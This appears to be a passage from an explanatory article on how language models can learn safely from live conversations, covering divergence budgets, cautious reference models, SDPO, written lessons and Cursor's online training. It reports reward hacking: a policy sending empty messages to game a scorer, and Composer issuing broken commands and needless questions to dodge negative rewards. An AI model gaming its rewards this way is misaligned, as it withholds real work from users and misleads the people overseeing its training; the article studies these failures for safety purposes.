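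With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, at 0.5. After the first empty turns, further ones added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same behavior and partly succeeded. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time.

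A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to do every time what the reference model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Spread over 256 tokens, the same budget looks strict, at about 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. They advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

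The experiment is small, with three runs at each budget after the researchers discarded one that had learned poorly. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues say their results support parts of the theory without confirming it directly. The policy did move from human-like behaviour to a simple, high-reward pattern while using little of its budget, as one would expect from the theorem.

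### A reference model that can ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary reference model with a more cautious one, which gives each reply the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible theories of how the staff behave. The table shows an example with two theories.

| Reply | Theory A | Theory B | Cautious reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the router | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
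| Book a technician | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Open the junction box | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 0.8, and the reference model asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. It selects the plausible theories by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, so with a small enough threshold the true theory is very likely to stay in the set forever. While it does, any reply the staff would never give has a reference probability of zero, so a policy with finite divergence cannot give it.

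This amounts to a ban, unlike the ordinary penalty. It covers everything the staff would never do, including things the designers haven't thought of. It also rules out good replies that the staff would never give, so the system can't improve on the staff by doing something entirely new.

The system asks for help less and less often, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. The staff can still have a lot of work, since a probability of 1/√t at turn t would meet this condition and produce about 200 requests in the first 10,000 turns.

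Nobody can yet build this reference model for a large language model, because the calculation is intractable. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

### Learning from the next message

Jaques and colleagues had to turn people's reactions into numerical rewards. Current language models can interpret a reaction directly, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train a model on the user's next message. The method, SDPO, has four steps.

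1. Record the conversation so far (x), the model's reply (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Show the same model x and o together, and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of y if it had known what the user would say.
3. Compare this with the original probability of each token:

   A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

4. Make tokens with a positive A_i more likely in similar conversations and tokens with a negative A_i less likely.

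In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model replies "Yes, water is wet," and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the first unnecessary token had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.03 with hindsight, its A_i is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. Training therefore makes the model less likely to add such words, without anyone having to rate the reply.

The researchers trained small open models on about 14,000 conversations that people had with older OpenAI models. They either selected conversations that contained feedback or took a random sample. The table shows the trained models' scores on three standard tests, where higher is better.

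| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (hard maths and coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

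Most scores improved, though maths and coding got slightly worse in two cases. Training Qwen3-4B just to copy the recorded replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The users' reactions therefore contained useful information that the replies did not.

The method can't learn from people who leave without answering, so the researchers couldn't use the 6,000 or so conversations, out of roughly 20,000 selected, that ended after one reply. Some of these people probably had what they needed and others had given up. The method usually responded little to an unrelated next message, but it occasionally treated a change of subject as mildly positive evidence, so a user who gives up on a problem and asks about something else could slightly reinforce the reply that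 failed.

A separate experiment tested whether the model could adapt to one user's preferences while in use. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual and simple answers, a judge preferred the trained model's replies in more than 85% of comparisons, rising to more than 95% after 200 interactions. When the simulated user's preferences flipped, the model changed its replies to match. However, the same language model played the user and judged the replies, so real people may be harder to please.

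Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their method to Bayes' rule in an idealised analysis. They assume that the model's probabilities after reading the next message behave as if they were a posterior:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) P(o | x, y)

They also assume that the user's message reflects the true value of the reply. Under these assumptions, training increases the user's hidden reward. The researchers acknowledge that a language model does not literally implement Bayes' rule. Even in the ideal case, the posterior is over replies, with no separate estimate of how often users are mistaken.

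For example, suppose the model correctly tells a user to take two tablets, and the user replies that the right dose is ten. If the model defers to this false correction, it assigns "ten" a higher probability in hindsight, and training may then change its answers to other users. A Bayesian learner with a good model of user errors would give such a message little weight.

The researchers warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive, misleading or prohibited replies, and that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Their method does not distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. They suggest developers might add principles to the text that introduces the next message, to guide how the model interprets that message. They also call for transparency and consent when companies train on conversations.

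### Written lessons from experience

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between experience and training in which the model writes down general lessons. The model reads records of its past attempts and adds new lessons to a list after each record. A frozen copy of the model is then given the lessons and acts as a teacher. Training makes the learner's replies more like the teacher's, though the learner isn't given the lessons. The improved model collects new records, and the process repeats.

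Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games without explaining the rules to the model. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Game, model and source of experience | No experience | Experience in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B, raw records | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
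| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B, written lessons | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B, its own lessons | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model's lessons | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |

Lessons were more useful than raw records, and the small model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. Adding more lessons to the prompt stopped helping after a point, but training the model on them raised performance further. The model still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

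The games provide much cleaner feedback than people do. A player who falls into a hole finds out at once, and the game never gives positive feedback for a wrong move, as a person might. Failures in the games also harm no one. One training round used at least 1,280 games, and at a success rate of 7.3% about 1,190 of them would be failures. A service could not fail that many customers to train its model. The paper's main text does not cover safety risks.

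One safety advantage of written lessons is that staff can read them before the model trains on them. They could remove a lesson such as "customers are happier when you agree with them", much as designers could inspect the rules that Chen, Zhou and colleagues derived from a trained policy. Dong and colleagues did not include such a review. Their lessons also lack the counts that a Bayesian system would keep, so a lesson based on one lucky game looks the same as one based on a hundred games.

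### Products that train on live use

Some companies already update language models from live use several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described in September 2025 how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept or reject. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, releasing a new version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab learns to show a suggestion only if the user's chance of accepting it is above a threshold.

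Cursor reports that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. Tab can show nothing and let the programmer keep typing, a convenient fallback that a dialogue system doesn't have when a user asks it a question.

At this scale, a bad version may also reach many people before the next one replaces it. If one version of Tab handled every request for two hours, that would be about 33 million requests. A faulty code suggestion is usually easy to reject, but the same schedule would be much riskier for medical advice, where harm may take weeks to appear.

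In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks and converses with the user. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor notes that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches.

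According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the model also learned to exploit the rewards. It produced broken commands to avoid negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The robot with two destinations loses a point for every question, so it eventually has to act. If questions carry no penalty but bad edits do, a learner can do well by asking questions indefinitely.

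Tests before release help only with failures they cover. A test of programming skill may miss a model that asks too many questions, just as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. It also matters when a test happens. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to train a coding assistant with an open-source framework. The framework updates the model from user feedback, then puts the updated model back into the assistant to collect more feedback. After this training, developers use an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, to decide whether to release the new model fully. Some users therefore receive the changing model before the test has shown that it is better.

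### What can stand in for a posterior

A language model gives every token a probability, but that probability doesn't measure the consequences of a reply. The model may assign 99% probability to "two" as the next word in "take two tablets", even if two tablets would harm this particular user. For safe exploration, designers need a calibrated estimate of harm, meaning that about 2% of the replies given a 2% chance of doing harm actually do harm.

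One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models and measure how much they disagree. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, and they may make the same mistakes if they start from the same pretrained model. If five models each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a danger, all five overlook it 0.03% of the time. If they share the error, all five overlook it 20% of the time, and they agree whenever they are wrong.

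Jaques and colleagues preferred dropout to keeping several networks because dropout needs only one trained model. Disagreement between runs depends partly on how many units the designers switch off, so they need to compare it with real outcomes before using it as a probability.

A cheaper option is to leave the language model unchanged and add a small Bayesian model that uses its hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used a closely related calculation to encourage variety. For a reply with hidden-state features h, they calculated

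bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

The sum is over the replies used for comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the bonus finite for features that have never occurred. In a Bayesian linear model, the variance of a reply's predicted value is proportional to this bonus. Suppose λ is 1 and the sum covers 99 replies, all with features (1, 0). Another such reply gets a bonus of 0.01, while a reply with features (0, 1) gets a bonus of 1, so the standard deviation of the second reply's predicted value is ten times as large.

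Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward while training models on problems whose answers a program can check. On a set of difficult competition problems, their model solved as many with 80 attempts at each problem as a model with standard training solved with 256. This shows that a language model's hidden state can guide exploration. But wrong answers harmed nobody in these tests, and a live user would not wait for 80 attempts.

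In a live system, designers would probably want to subtract the bonus rather than add it, or use it to decide which replies need checking. The bonus could still make a dangerous reply look familiar because a harmless one has a similar hidden state, as could happen with an unsuitable kernel. The training method of Tuyls and colleagues also calculates the bonus by comparing a reply only with others to the same question in the same batch, so the bonus does not reflect how much experience earlier users have provided.

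A language model can also update within a conversation, without any change to its weights. If a caller says that restarting the router didn't work, the model can suggest something else. This kind of learning is relatively safe for other users, because it ends with the conversation unless developers later train on the transcript. Designers can test whether the learning resembles Bayesian updating. For example, if the order of ten past results carries no information, shuffling the results should not change the model's estimate of how often a reply works.

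Tuyls, Kleine Buening, Dong and their colleagues all measured how well models performed tasks. Their results do not show whether any of these estimates would predict that a system was about to harm someone.

### Which guarantees carry over

The guarantees that depend on Bayesian planning mostly do not carry over to a language model that trains on its own conversations. They require a prior that gives enough probability to the truth, and nobody knows how to write such a prior over billions of weights or check one that is implicit in them. SDPO and Dong and colleagues' method keep no posterior over the unknown parameters, so the theorems do not apply to them. ZO-LBPG offers a guarantee without a posterior, but its language-model test changed only eight parameters.

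The older methods still work when designers give the learner a small set of choices. The language model could write the words while a Bayesian learner decides whether to suggest a restart, ask another question or book a technician. The learner would keep counts for each choice and could plan with them as before. But those counts depend on how a particular version of the language model words the choices. If a company replaces that version every five hours, it has to discount the old counts or check that they still apply.

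Limits outside the model, such as a billing program that rejects any refund above £50, also carry over. Free text is harder to control this way, because a filter has to interpret the text before rejecting it and can make mistakes.

For the rest, designers have to rely on testing. If experts check 3,000 replies and find no harmful ones, the designers can be 95% confident that the rate on similar questions is below 0.1%. A service that gives a million replies a day could still give up to 1,000 harmful ones a day. The test applies only to the version that produced the replies, so a company that releases a new version every five hours would need about 14,400 expert checks a day to keep even this level of assurance.
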